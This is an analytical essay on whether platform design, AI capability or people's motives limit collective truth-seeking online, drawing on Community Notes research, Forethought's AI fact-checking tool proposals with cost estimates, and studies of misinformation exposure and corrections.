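Communities such as churches or public broadcasters would pay to give this kind of content more weight in their members' feeds, or accept advertising aimed at the whole group. That would give platforms a reason to sell something besides individual attention. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modeled people's behavior in enough detail to prove that the plan would work as they hope. They suggest trials that measure, among other things, whether people become less wrong about what the other side believes.

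X's current formula has no term for truth, and neither plan adds one. Ovadya and Thorburn define the goal of bridging as mutual understanding and trust across divides, and they warn that bridging may be too neutral where the quality of information matters much more. Puppy videos win approval from all camps, and a prejudice that both camps share can too. A label saying "Americans are debating this" on the rumor about Spencer Pratt's votes would have been correct but would have given readers no information about the count.

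Community Notes avoids much of this problem because it uses bridging only to judge whether a short, sourced text is helpful. A like on an ordinary post involves no such judgment, so the accuracy of notes is weak evidence that bridging would make a whole feed more accurate. Experiments with feeds have to settle that question.

These plans also involve AI. Weyl and colleagues would have a language model summarize each side's arguments, with rigorous cross-checking because such models make things up. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that AI that leads discussions as well as a skilled human facilitator might one day replace their cruder formulas. Both groups, though, object mainly to what platforms optimize for.

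### Wikipedia

Much older institutions also improved public information by changing their rules. Weyl and colleagues point to the American press, which was deeply polarized before the Second World War. In 1942 the publisher Henry Luce asked Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, to lead a commission on press freedom and responsibility. In its 1947 report, the commission asked newspapers to separate news from opinion, to treat as news what people across a diverse society could agree on, and to represent divisive opinions fairly. Applying those principles became a large part of an editor's job.

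Weyl and colleagues see a similar approach in Wikipedia, which requires articles to take a neutral point of view and has procedures for reaching consensus. Wikipedia also expects editors to support claims with published sources. It had millions of articles long before useful language models existed.

Wikipedia's layout matters as much as its rules. Everyone who looks up a topic in a given language gets the same article, so editors who disagree have to settle on one text. On X, each camp can post its own version, and the feed shows each audience the version it is likely to enjoy. Wikipedia has no such feed and is funded by donations, so it gains little from making an article more provocative. Even so, Coleman saw problems with trust and bias on Wikipedia, and he hoped Community Notes could overcome them.

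Volunteers' work also stays useful longer on an encyclopedia. An hour spent improving an article about vaccines can help readers for years, while an hour spent on a note about a viral post may help for only a day, and the next post needs its own note. Community Notes reduces this repeated work with media notes, which attach to an image or video and appear on every post that uses it. This is another good design feature that doesn't require a language model. But it works only when posts share the same image or video, and most rumors can spread in new words.

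### From one success to a bottleneck

Community Notes shows that a real improvement doesn't always require AI, but that alone doesn't show that platform design is the bottleneck today.

Community Notes launched across the United States in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Any improvement in that period would have happened without a capable AI writer, whether or not one would have helped. We therefore can't judge how useful today's models are from those earlier successes.

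A successful design change can also make AI more important. Suppose a better rating system gets 60% of accurate notes approved, but volunteers write accurate notes for only 10% of the misleading posts that people notice. If the other stages pass the same shares as in the earlier example, the share of the audience that ends up corrected is

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

Perfect judging would now raise the total only to 2%, while perfect writing would raise it to 12%. There was always a shortage of writers, but it mattered less while the raters were blocking most notes.

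Knowing which stage is weakest isn't enough to know how to fix it. A platform short of writers could change its rewards by paying people to write, or it could let AI do the writing. A platform whose raters are deadlocked could lower its threshold, recruit different raters or try AI-written notes that both camps find fairer. The history of Birdwatch doesn't show which of these options is cheapest and works best.

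X itself came to see a use for language models. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) argues that the models can provide context quickly and with little human effort, and that people's ratings can in turn improve them. The paper appeared about three months before AI programs began proposing notes.

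## The case for better AI

Advocates of better AI think that a shortage of skilled labor is a major limit on collective truth-seeking, and that AI can end the shortage.

### Finnveden's argument

Lukas Finnveden made the case for better AI in a 2024 essay for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects AI to take over the work of finding things out and explaining them to people. He means future systems that can do almost any economically valuable task, so his argument doesn't depend on what chatbots could do in 2024.

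Such systems would let people investigate questions they would never pay an analyst to look into, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Researchers can also control what an AI has seen, which they can't do with a historian who already knows what happened. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 2000, ask it to forecast the next 20 years, and compare several methods of reasoning on the same questions.

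Finnveden wants AI's skill at finding truth to advance ahead of its other skills. For example, he compares how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything at all. Suppose an AI can convince 80% of listeners of any claim, true or false. Being convinced by it is then no evidence that a claim is true. If its success rate with false claims falls to 20%, being convinced is four-to-one evidence for the claim.

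He also argues that developers can improve AI more easily at building technology than at understanding the world. Engineers find out quickly whether a program runs, while someone who forecasts the effects of a policy may wait years for an answer and has to correct for political bias. He fears that new technology will therefore arrive before people understand its dangers. He attributes most of the risk of AI takeover to "unforced errors". He says his own estimate of that risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it, though this is a personal judgment not based on a model.

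Finnveden argues against waiting for better AI to fix the problem later, because early choices may stick. People who reason badly are bad at recognizing better methods, so poor reasoning can sustain itself. People may also support a new method more readily before they learn that it contradicts their views. He calls these plausibility arguments and considers them weaker than the argument that AI's influence will be large.

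Many of the ideas come from the researcher Carl Shulman, as Finnveden acknowledges. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Shulman used Covid as his main example. A local official who sees the first cases of a new disease has reason to play them down. If the official can point to an AI adviser with an excellent record, reporting the outbreak becomes the safer choice. Similarly, a politician who pays for a vaccine before the trials finish will look foolish if it fails. If voters know what the trusted adviser recommended, ignoring the advice is also risky. In both cases better information changes people's incentives, so Shulman doesn't treat incentives as a separate problem.

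His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power, that people often distrust sources with excellent records, and that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay the vaccine. Shulman agreed that trust needs separate work. He would have people trusted by each political faction help build and audit the models. If conservatives and progressives each got answers they didn't expect from a model made by their own side, the two sides might converge.

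Shulman also argues that much of the skill of finding truth comes with general ability, since an AI that writes software has to predict whether the program will crash. AI companies will then supply most of that skill for commercial reasons, which weakens the case for special effort. Finnveden accepts much of this and advises against projects that more computing power or commercial investment will soon overtake. He prefers work such as generating forecasting questions automatically, or testing which kinds of argument lead people to the truth where answers are hard to check. The argument that AI will matter a great deal is therefore strong, but the argument that a few well-chosen projects can steer it is more tentative.

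### Five tools that need more labor than volunteers have

The design sketches that Forethought published in December 2025 are more concrete. They describe five tools that near-term AI could power.

The first would put notes on any web page. One AI system would write a short note about a questionable claim, backed by a longer, sourced report. Another would predict whether a large majority of that page's readers would find the note helpful, so that it could appear before many people had rated it. Readers' actual ratings would correct the predictions. Volunteers have spent something like a million hours rating Community Notes on one platform, and they couldn't do the same for the whole web.

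Rhetoric highlighting would underline misleading sentences as people read or write. The program would split a text into claims, fetch the passages the text cites, look for problems such as selective quotation or loaded language, and flag only the ones that matter. It might have caught the early Birdwatch note that cited a *Time* article as evidence of a "cabal" the article didn't describe. Forethought estimates that an hour's reading contains about 600 sentences, so a volunteer spending one minute on each would need ten hours to annotate them.

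Reliability tracking would score public figures on their past statements. A program would collect what a politician or pundit had said, sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check each against primary sources or later events. A full record might include 10,000 claims. At 20 minutes each, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to check them, or over a year and a half of full-time work. For claims too vague to score, Forethought suggests averaging over their plausible meanings. People could also delete statements that had aged badly, so the program would need to count deletions.

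Tests of AI systems' honesty would help people decide which systems to trust. In a "flip test", the tester poses the same scenario twice and changes only the company or party involved. If the answers differ systematically, the system is biased. Another test measures calibration. If a system is well calibrated, the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out true about 70% of the time. Testers can use a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). If a system is 70% sure and says so, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 90% instead, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. People can write such tests, but running thousands of paired questions on every new model requires software.

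An AI that traces provenance would let a reader click on a claim and follow it back through each citation to the original data. It would also look for articles that cite each other in a circle. A person can do this for one claim by reading every document in the chain, but not for every claim on a page. But if the AI gets each link right 95% of the time, it gets a whole ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time.

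### What the tools would cost

Forethought estimates that covering a tweet, including deciding whether it needs a note, would take about 1,000 tokens of output and cost between $0.01 and $0.10. (A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one.) That implies a price of $10 to $100 per million tokens, which Forethought associates with high-quality models. Screening a million tweets would therefore cost $10,000 to $100,000. For a tweet with 10,000 readers, even $0.10 is only a thousandth of a cent per reader.

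The estimate counts only the tokens the model writes, but a model that researches a claim also has to read. Reading 50,000 tokens of web pages at an assumed $2 per million would add $0.10. Forethought calls the 1,000-token figure a very rough guess and thinks 10,000 is probably too high. Even at 10,000 tokens plus the reading, the cost would be at most $1.10, which is small for anything that thousands of people see.

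Rhetoric highlighting costs much more. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, that each page has 20 sentences, and that the program calls the model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens each time:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens

The multiplication is right. At the prices behind the tweet estimate, annotating an hour of reading would cost $30 to $300. Forethought gives a wider range, from $1 to hundreds of dollars, and the $1 figure requires a model that costs about $0.33 per million tokens. Few people would pay $30 an hour to read the news. But the program only has to annotate each article once, so a three-page article that costs $3 to $30 to annotate would cost at most $0.003 per reader if 10,000 people read it.

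Forethought estimates that reliability tracking would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person assessed. The top of that range looks low for a thorough assessment. Checking 10,000 claims at 5,000 tokens each would take 50 million tokens, or $500 to $5,000 at the same prices. Forethought does suggest sampling, and checking a random sample of 500 claims would cost only $25 to $250.

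So cost is a serious obstacle only if each reader has to pay separately. This supports the claim that AI can do work nobody could afford before, at least if the work is accurate enough to be useful.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people say in public. Suppose a false claim gains a pundit 10 units of attention but loses them 100 units of reputation if readers find out. At a 2% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 2 units, which is less than the gain, but at 20% it is 20 units, which is more. If AI makes checking easy enough to push the chance of exposure past 10%, honesty becomes the better strategy even for someone who cares nothing about the truth. Advocates of platform design say the rewards are the problem, and AI could change them in this way. This works only if exposure harms the pundit, which depends on the audience.

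### How the bottleneck moved

In 2024, Finnveden worried that AI might not yet be good enough to be really useful for forecasting, even inside AI companies. Model quality still limits how good the tools can be, but by 2026 Forethought saw a lack of development effort as the bigger constraint, because several applications could already be very useful but nobody had built them.

Forethought expects AI to do more and more of that development too, including design, programming and experiments. Progress would then be limited by things that AI-driven development doesn't supply. One is computing power, which well-funded groups can buy more of. Another is adoption and trust, since people have to use a tool to benefit from it, and a widely trusted tool may not deserve that trust.

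The last is what Forethought calls ground truth, a way to tell whether a tool's answers are good. AI became good at programming partly because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Forecasts also get a clear score eventually. No similar test shows whether an explanation has clarified a subject or merely left the reader satisfied. Developers can ask people to judge, but judging then becomes the slow part. If a project needs 10 hours of human judgment and 90 hours of other work, and AI cuts the 90 hours to one, judgment grows from a tenth of the total time to ten-elevenths. Training an AI on whatever people find helpful is faster, but it may teach the AI to be persuasive instead of accurate.

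Tools that track misinformation have another problem, because any advantage responsible groups have in using them may not last. The tools currently need editorial judgment and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible groups have more of both. If computing power can replace those skills, propagandists can buy it as easily as newspapers can.

This account lends a lot of support to the case for better platforms. If useful tools could exist today and don't, a better model isn't the main thing missing. Advocates of platform design say platforms could have built Community Notes earlier but had made nobody responsible for it, and Forethought makes much the same complaint about development effort. Forethought also doubts that most people will look for such tools, and suggests building them into social media and browsers, which would need the consent of the companies that run them. A separate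 browser tool needs no platform's permission, but if only 1% of readers install it, it can correct at most that 1%.

Supporters of better AI can still argue that better models would improve the tools, and that AI-driven development would let small groups build things that only large companies can build now. But Forethought's account of the situation in 2026 is closer to the view that platform design limits collective truth-seeking than to the view that AI capability does.

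### Do cheap falsehoods require cheap checking?

Another argument for AI tools is that if AI makes falsehoods almost free to produce, human checkers won't keep up unless AI helps them too. Shulman wants honest AI assistance to grow in influence faster than AI disinformation. Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that influence operations of a quality that was impossible in 2016 are now very cheap, and that their operators can keep altering a post until some version gets past moderation.

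Suppose, using invented prices, that a false post costs $0.01 to generate and that a person paid $20 an hour needs half an hour to check it. Checking the post then costs 1,000 times as much as generating it, and an AI checker at $0.10 per post would reduce that to ten times. But checkers can ignore posts that nobody sees. If only five of a thousand false posts find an audience, people could check those five by hand. The argument for AI as a defense therefore depends on how widely AI-made falsehoods spread.

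Most of the evidence on actual influence campaigns is less dramatic than the warning in *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), from NATO StratCom COE, a research center in Riga. That report describes a "fundamental transformation" in which AI-driven systems adopt changing personas and imitate human behavior. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), written for the social network analysis company Graphika, reviewed well-documented influence operations and found that AI had made them faster and larger, but their quality was low and few real users engaged with them. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, some posing as fact-checking organizations, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published articles. A Chinese network reposted state television stories under other names, with the broadcaster's logo still visible in some of the pictures.

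Later reports also found little evidence that foreign influence campaigns succeed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reports no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centers had meaningful reach beyond its own activity. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reports that a classified US assessment found no successful interference by any foreign adversary in the presidential election, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. CREST's *Disinformation*, a research summary on the 2024 elections, describes direct American exposure to such operations as tiny. It adds that they may have small, short-lived effects on less prominent issues, and that hardly anyone has studied them in conflict zones.

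Propagandists also seem to have a bottleneck, which is finding readers. Writing was never their scarcest resource, so making it easier helped them less than many people expected.

However, this evidence covers only the campaigns that researchers catch, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. The campaigns' quality is probably improving too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. The researcher Darren Linvill said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

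Covert foreign campaigns are also only one source of AI-made falsehoods. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) finds that AI-generated items make up a larger share of viral misinformation posts than of misinformation posts in general, by an average factor of 1.56 for images and 1.25 for video. A post counts as viral if its likes, replies and reposts put it in the top 1% for that month and type of media. AI-made fakes can evidently spread well, though this could be because of, say, their dramatic subjects rather than because AI made them.

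American campaigns now use AI in their advertising too, often without disclosing it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Yet Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that they had little success in the midterms. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. He might have won by more without the fakes, so his victory is only weak evidence that they had no effect. Experts in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suspect that the real harm is deeper divisions and lost trust, which election results don't measure.

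Talarico's campaign also produced the best recent example of why speed matters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a video that falsely accused him of misconduct appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers traced it to a Russia-linked group. More than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The problem here was a single fake rather than a flood of material, and a correction that took 15 hours would have missed much of the video's audience.

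But AI also made this case worse. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a data void, a period when a claim is online but authoritative reporting about it isn't. An AI checker that relies on published sources is weakest during this period.

AI fact-checking works better once the facts are on record. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a test in which chatbots and AI search summaries gave mostly accurate answers (92% to 95% of the time) about when, where and how to vote, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots consistently disputed familiar election conspiracy theories. But most of the chatbots failed to recognize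 AI-generated images, audio and video, even those they had made themselves.

The defensive argument is weaker than it first appears. AI-made falsehoods have limited reach, so people don't need to match their volume, and today's AI is least reliable on new, fabricated recordings, where its speed would help most. AI can still help by finding the few fakes that are starting to spread and telling readers when the evidence is thin, though someone may still have to call the candidate's office to find out what happened.

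## The case that people's motives are the limit

The third answer in this dispute is that people's motives limit collective truth-seeking. Many people look for claims that suit their side, and they have little personal reason to be accurate about politics. Advocates of better platforms and those of better AI both tend to assume that people would use accurate information if they had it. Forethought, for example, hopes that lying will hurt pundits once claims are easy to check, but audiences often don't mind the lies, and then a pundit loses nothing by telling them.

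### What one voter gains by checking

Economists call it "rational ignorance" when people sensibly decide not to find something out because doing so would take more time or money than the answer is worth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a voter hears a claim about a candidate's tax plan, and that electing the right candidate is worth $5,000 to her. Checking the claim takes 20 minutes. She values her time at $15 an hour, so the check costs her $5. There is a 10% chance that the answer will change her vote, and a 1 in 10 million chance that her vote will decide the election. Her expected benefit is

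0.1 × 1/10,000,000 × $5,000 = $0.00005.

The check costs 100,000 times as much as she can expect to gain. If she were buying a used car with $5,000 at stake, a check with the same 10% chance of changing her mind would be worth $500, because she alone decides which car she gets.

An AI that answered in ten seconds would cut the cost to about four cents, which is still more than 800 times the benefit. But this voter is unusually selfish. Suppose she also thinks the right candidate would make 100 million people $100 better off, and she values a dollar for a stranger as much as one cent for herself. The result of the election is then worth $100 million to her, and the expected benefit of checking rises to about $1. That easily justifies ten seconds of checking but not 20 minutes, so the AI would make checking worthwhile for her.

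Other people stand to lose something by checking a claim. A voter may not want to learn that her favorite argument against a candidate she dislikes is false. Suppose she would pay $3 to go on believing it, and there is a 50% chance that checking would end her belief. Her expected loss is $1.50, so she won't check even if it costs nothing.

AI can therefore do a lot about ignorance that comes from the cost of checking, but much less about ignorance that people prefer.

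### A market for reasons

In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2022) focuses mainly on the second kind. He starts from the idea that beliefs can benefit people whether or not they are accurate, for example by comforting them or by showing friends that they are loyal to the group.

But people can't simply decide to believe something, and no bribe could make someone believe that Paris is in Spain. Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable.

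Finding good justifications takes work, so when millions of people want to hold the same belief, somebody can make a living by doing that work for them. Williams calls the result a rationalization market. Audiences reward producers with subscriptions, attention and admiration, and the producers with the most convincing reasons do best. Nobody involved has to see it this way. The producers advertise themselves as objective, and their audiences think they are getting the news.

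Most of what this market supplies is true. Williams cites research by Puglisi and Snyder, who found that newspapers with mainly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, while papers with mainly Republican readers did the reverse. A fact-checker could approve every article in both kinds of paper. Selective coverage is therefore a problem for any system that checks claims one at a time, including Community Notes, although a note can at least supply a fact that a post left out.

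Readers also seem to influence a newspaper's slant more than owners do. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that once they accounted for geography and readers' politics, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two picked at random.

Williams describes his article as speculative and accepts that some of the evidence has innocent explanations. For example, people may choose sources they agree with because they honestly consider them more reliable. He thinks this can't fully explain their choices, because experiments show that partisans will pay to avoid the other side's arguments. He also notes that Republican voters largely accepted their party's new positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to fear Democrats. Party loyalty seems to have mattered more to these voters than their views on those policies.

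The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier stresses how hard people are to fool. According to Williams's summary of his book in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, most propaganda campaigns in history failed or had little effect, especially when they contradicted what people already believed. In Nautilus' *What is misinformation doing to us?*, Williams reconciles this with a market in bad arguments by arguing that people judge sources carefully when they want the truth and relax when a claim supports something they would like to believe. Mercier likewise thinks people need only check a justification superficially, because they have already reached the conclusion.

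Sacha Altay, a social scientist whom Williams also quotes, says that people who end up in online rabbit holes "jump in and dig" rather than fall in passively. Shares and likes are poor evidence that anyone has been fooled, because people share false stories as jokes, in anger or to show which side they are on.

Surveys can exaggerate false belief too. Luskin and colleagues found that 25% of answers were wrong when a questionnaire encouraged guessing, compared with 16% when people could say they didn't know. Only about 5% were both wrong and confident. This is evidence against the view that motives are the main limit, at least for the questions in this study, because people who are guessing have no belief to defend and might welcome a correct answer.

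### Who sees false content

If demand drives the spread of false claims, a few people who seek them out should account for most exposure. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and found roughly this pattern. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, lists similar results. Lyons and King found the same pattern for health information, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*.

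| Type of content | Group | Group's share of exposure or visits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious sites on Twitter, 2016 election | 1% of users | 80% | Budak and colleagues |
| Fake-news web pages, 2018 | 1% of Americans studied | 65.3% | *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* |
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% | Budak and colleagues |
| Low-credibility health sites, published 2026 | 10% of participants | more than three-quarters | University of Utah |

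The heaviest consumers often find this material without help from an algorithm. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels, and many viewers had subscribed or followed links from other sites. When the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, and their total consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably change. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment that nudged followers of misinformation accounts but didn't change whom they followed. HealthDay's *Exposure to low-credibility health content limited but increases with age* (2026) notes that people in the health study who already believed inaccurate claims were more likely to encounter low-credibility content.

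Newer election data also support this view. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* tracked the browsing of 1,069 American adults. A smaller share visited untrustworthy sites than in 2020 (about 26%) or 2016, but those who did visit went more often. AI-generated sites reached more people than before, though they made up only a small fraction of the total. In Verasight's April 2025 survey for *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites*, 56% wrongly thought the share of visitors had risen since 2020, and only 8% thought it had fallen.

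The largest study is *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which covers all active American adults on both platforms. The average user saw little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. In an experiment lasting several months during the 2020 election, the researchers cut volunteers' exposure to these sources by about 70%. They found no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes chosen in advance. This suggests these sources weren't changing many minds in the short run, although the volunteers may have included few of the heaviest consumers.

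But nearly all these studies count visits to bad sources, not exposure to false claims. A list of untrustworthy websites would have missed the Pratt rumor, because it began with real totals from ordinary news sites. Budak and colleagues themselves stress that politicians and television carry falsehoods to far larger audiences than most fringe sites reach.

That would help explain how false beliefs can be common when fake-news sites are not. Williams cites survey data in which over 60% of Republicans considered Joe Biden's presidency illegitimate. A tiny fringe of heavy readers can't account for a figure that large. *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (Dahlke and Hancock, 2025) did find that people who visited untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to believe the certified winner hadn't won in 2020. But people who already doubted the result may have been more likely to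 visit those sites. Researchers still disagree about the scale of the harm, and Scientific American describes a commentary in *Nature* arguing that misinformation threatens democracy more than people think.

### What corrections change

If people use claims mainly to justify loyalties they already have, a correction should change what they believe about the claim but rarely how they vote. Williams points to work by Nyhan and colleagues, who found that when claims favoring their party were corrected, partisans accepted the corrections but supported the party no less. Kim and Kim similarly found that after the rumor that Barack Obama was a Muslim spread, belief in it rose almost entirely among people already inclined to dislike him, with no measurable effect on whether people intended to vote for him.

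These results are weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than they look. Someone with twenty reasons to prefer a candidate still has nineteen after a fact-checker refutes one, so a reasonable voter would usually vote the same way.

They also show that corrections do much of what their designers want. A reader who learns from a note that a post is misleading has learned something true, even if she still supports the same party. The view that motives are the limit gives much more reason for pessimism about politics than about whether people can learn particular facts. Loyalty does become a problem for fact-checking when it stops people from accepting a correction, or stops raters from letting anyone see it, as probably happened with the Pratt notes.

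### Where the motives come from

Advocates of better platforms can accept much of this but reply that platforms help create the motives. In Williams's own account, people produce rationalizations partly for followers, likes and retweets. A platform decides which of these numbers to display and which accounts to pay, so it controls some of the rewards for rationalizing. Experiments that change those rewards can test how much they matter.

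The demand also varies with circumstances. Affective polarization, meaning dislike of opposing parties, fell in half of the twelve wealthy countries that Levi Boxell and colleagues compared over four decades. It rose most in the United States, where the increase began long before social media. Williams takes this as evidence against blaming platforms. It is also a reason not to treat partisan motives as fixed, although what reduces them may be well outside a platform's control.

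Treating demand as the main explanation also poses a difficulty. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, calls the demand for misinformation "the real root of the problem" and adds that bias in judging political information is roughly equal on left and right. Williams agrees that motivated reasoning is about as common on both sides. But he reports that fake news is far more prominent among conservative audiences, and that 30% to 40% of liberal voters endorse claims of election fraud when their party loses, while more than 60% of Republicans doubt the 2020 result. If motives are similar and beliefs differ this much, something besides motives must matter. Williams points to Republican leaders' campaign about that election and to conservatives' distrust of institutions that educated liberals dominate.

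Distrust is a separate obstacle. A person may badly want the truth about vaccines and still ignore a correction because she thinks its source is biased. Better motives wouldn't help her, but a correction from people she trusts might.

Even strongly motivated people need plausible reasons for their beliefs, so evidence has some influence on them. Williams mentions experiments by Redlawsk and colleagues that found an "affective tipping point", at which the evidence against a favored opinion becomes so overwhelming that people give it up. Better checking can bring that point closer by making weak justifications harder to defend. But AI can also help the people who supply those justifications, since a chatbot can draft good excuses as well as good rebuttals.

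### Whether AI changes the picture

Williams has become more interested in what AI might do. In a March 2026 essay, which Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, he calls language models "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards expert opinion after social media moved it towards the public. According to Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*, he expects this effect to be marginal and thinks policy matters more.

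Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, explains why chatbots might not cater to people's demand for rationalizations. Companies train their models on very similar text, so the models give similar answers on basic facts, often to people who don't want to hear them. He says this is true even of Musk's Grok. A cable channel can choose to serve a partisan audience, but the leading chatbots serve people of all parties, most of whom also want help with work or homework.

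The theory of rationalization markets predicts that somebody will try to sell each side a more agreeable chatbot. Whether it catches on depends on how much accuracy its users would give up for agreement. Someone who uses the same assistant for her taxes and her politics has a reason to want an accurate one.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, are more doubtful. They expect AI mostly to reinforce what people already read and do, and they think most people will keep consuming little political news. They also expect lasting persuasion of the public at scale to remain difficult. This fits the calculation that even a ten-second check isn't worth the trouble to a selfish voter.

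*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) offers some evidence that motives are less of a barrier in conversation, since it challenges the assumption that facts can't move people who want to believe a conspiracy theory. But a person has to start or agree to such a conversation before it can change her mind, whereas a note under a post reaches people who didn't ask for it.

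## What Community Notes achieved before AI wrote notes

A note under a post helps readers only if it is accurate, they believe it, and it appears while they are still looking at the post. Researchers have tested all three on notes from the period before September 2025, when only people could propose them. The notes did well on accuracy and fairly well on trust, but most never appeared or appeared too late.

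### Accuracy

In *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues (2024) identified 657 notes about Covid vaccines from the year after Community Notes launched worldwide. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). UC San Diego, which led the study, reports that 97.5% of the notes were entirely accurate, 2% were partially accurate because they dealt with questions scientists still debate, and 0.5% were inaccurate (Qualcomm Institute, *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*).

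In later papers, Miller and colleagues round the main figure to 97% and Laprevotte rounds it to 98%. The difference hardly matters, because the sample is only large enough to place the true rate between about 94% and 99%.

Vaccines are a favorable topic for volunteers, because there is a large scientific literature to cite and the notes mostly dealt with obvious misinformation. The figure also doesn't measure how much the raters contributed to accuracy, which would require checking the notes they turned down as well. On the Pratt rumor, 51 of the 60 notes that never appeared (85%) were accurate. If that is at all typical, many of the writers were already careful, and the rating system holds back far more true notes than false ones.

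### Trust

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts, half of them misleading. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group saw only the posts. The second saw each misleading post with a bare warning label from expert fact-checkers, the third with a bare label from community fact-checkers, and the fourth with a real Community Note.

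On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated their trust in the expert label at 0.59, the community label at 0.57 and the note at 0.63. They trusted an explanation more than a bare label, but they didn't trust volunteers more than experts. Because the expert label came without an explanation, the experiment didn't test whether a volunteer's note does better than a short explanation by a professional. *Trust the crowd* found crowdsourced fact-checking about as effective as expert fact-checking at reducing confidence in misinformation.

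Trump supporters trusted the notes less than Biden supporters did (0.58 versus 0.68). But when a misleading post favored their own side, the note was still 4.5 percentage points better than the expert label at convincing them that the post was misleading.

Warnings also affect how people see posts that don't carry one. Participants rated misleading posts as 9.6 points more misleading when they had notes, and 7.1 points more when they had expert labels. But they also rated posts without a warning as less misleading, by 3.2 points in the notes group and 5.2 points in the expert label group. This was a benefit in the experiment, because every misleading post had a warning and the other posts were not misleading. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore averaged the two effects, which left notes only slightly ahead of expert labels (6.4 points against 6.1). On X, most misleading posts carry no note,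 so the extra trust in posts without a warning would often be mistaken, and the smaller side effect of notes is an advantage.

The Birdwatch team decided early on to replace the heading "This is misleading information" with gentler wording. In a follow-up experiment with 675 people, adding an explicit warning to a note made people slightly better at spotting misleading posts. Average trust did not change, but trust fell by 2.6 points among Biden supporters and rose by 2.5 points among Trump supporters. The gentler wording may therefore have made notes slightly less clear to readers.

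Twitter's own survey from April 2022 shows some sign of loyalty influencing people's judgments. Wojcik and colleagues found that 44% of people who saw a note strongly disagreed with the misleading claim, compared with 29% of those who didn't. But the notes had no significant effect on whether people said the tweet was accurate. The researchers speculate that people accept that a particular fact is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

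### What happens after a note appears

Twitter ran the cleanest test of whether notes change behavior. Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose which users saw notes during normal use. Those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the tweets with notes than users who didn't see them. The true effect was probably somewhat larger, because delays in the data put some people in the wrong group.

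This experiment measures individual behavior, but someone who doesn't repost also doesn't expose the post to others who might have reposted it. Suppose 100 people would repost directly from the author, and each repost would lead to half a further repost on average. The total would be 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or 200. If notes make everyone 30% less likely to repost, there are 70 direct reposts, each repost leads to 0.35 more on average, and the total falls by 46% to about 108.

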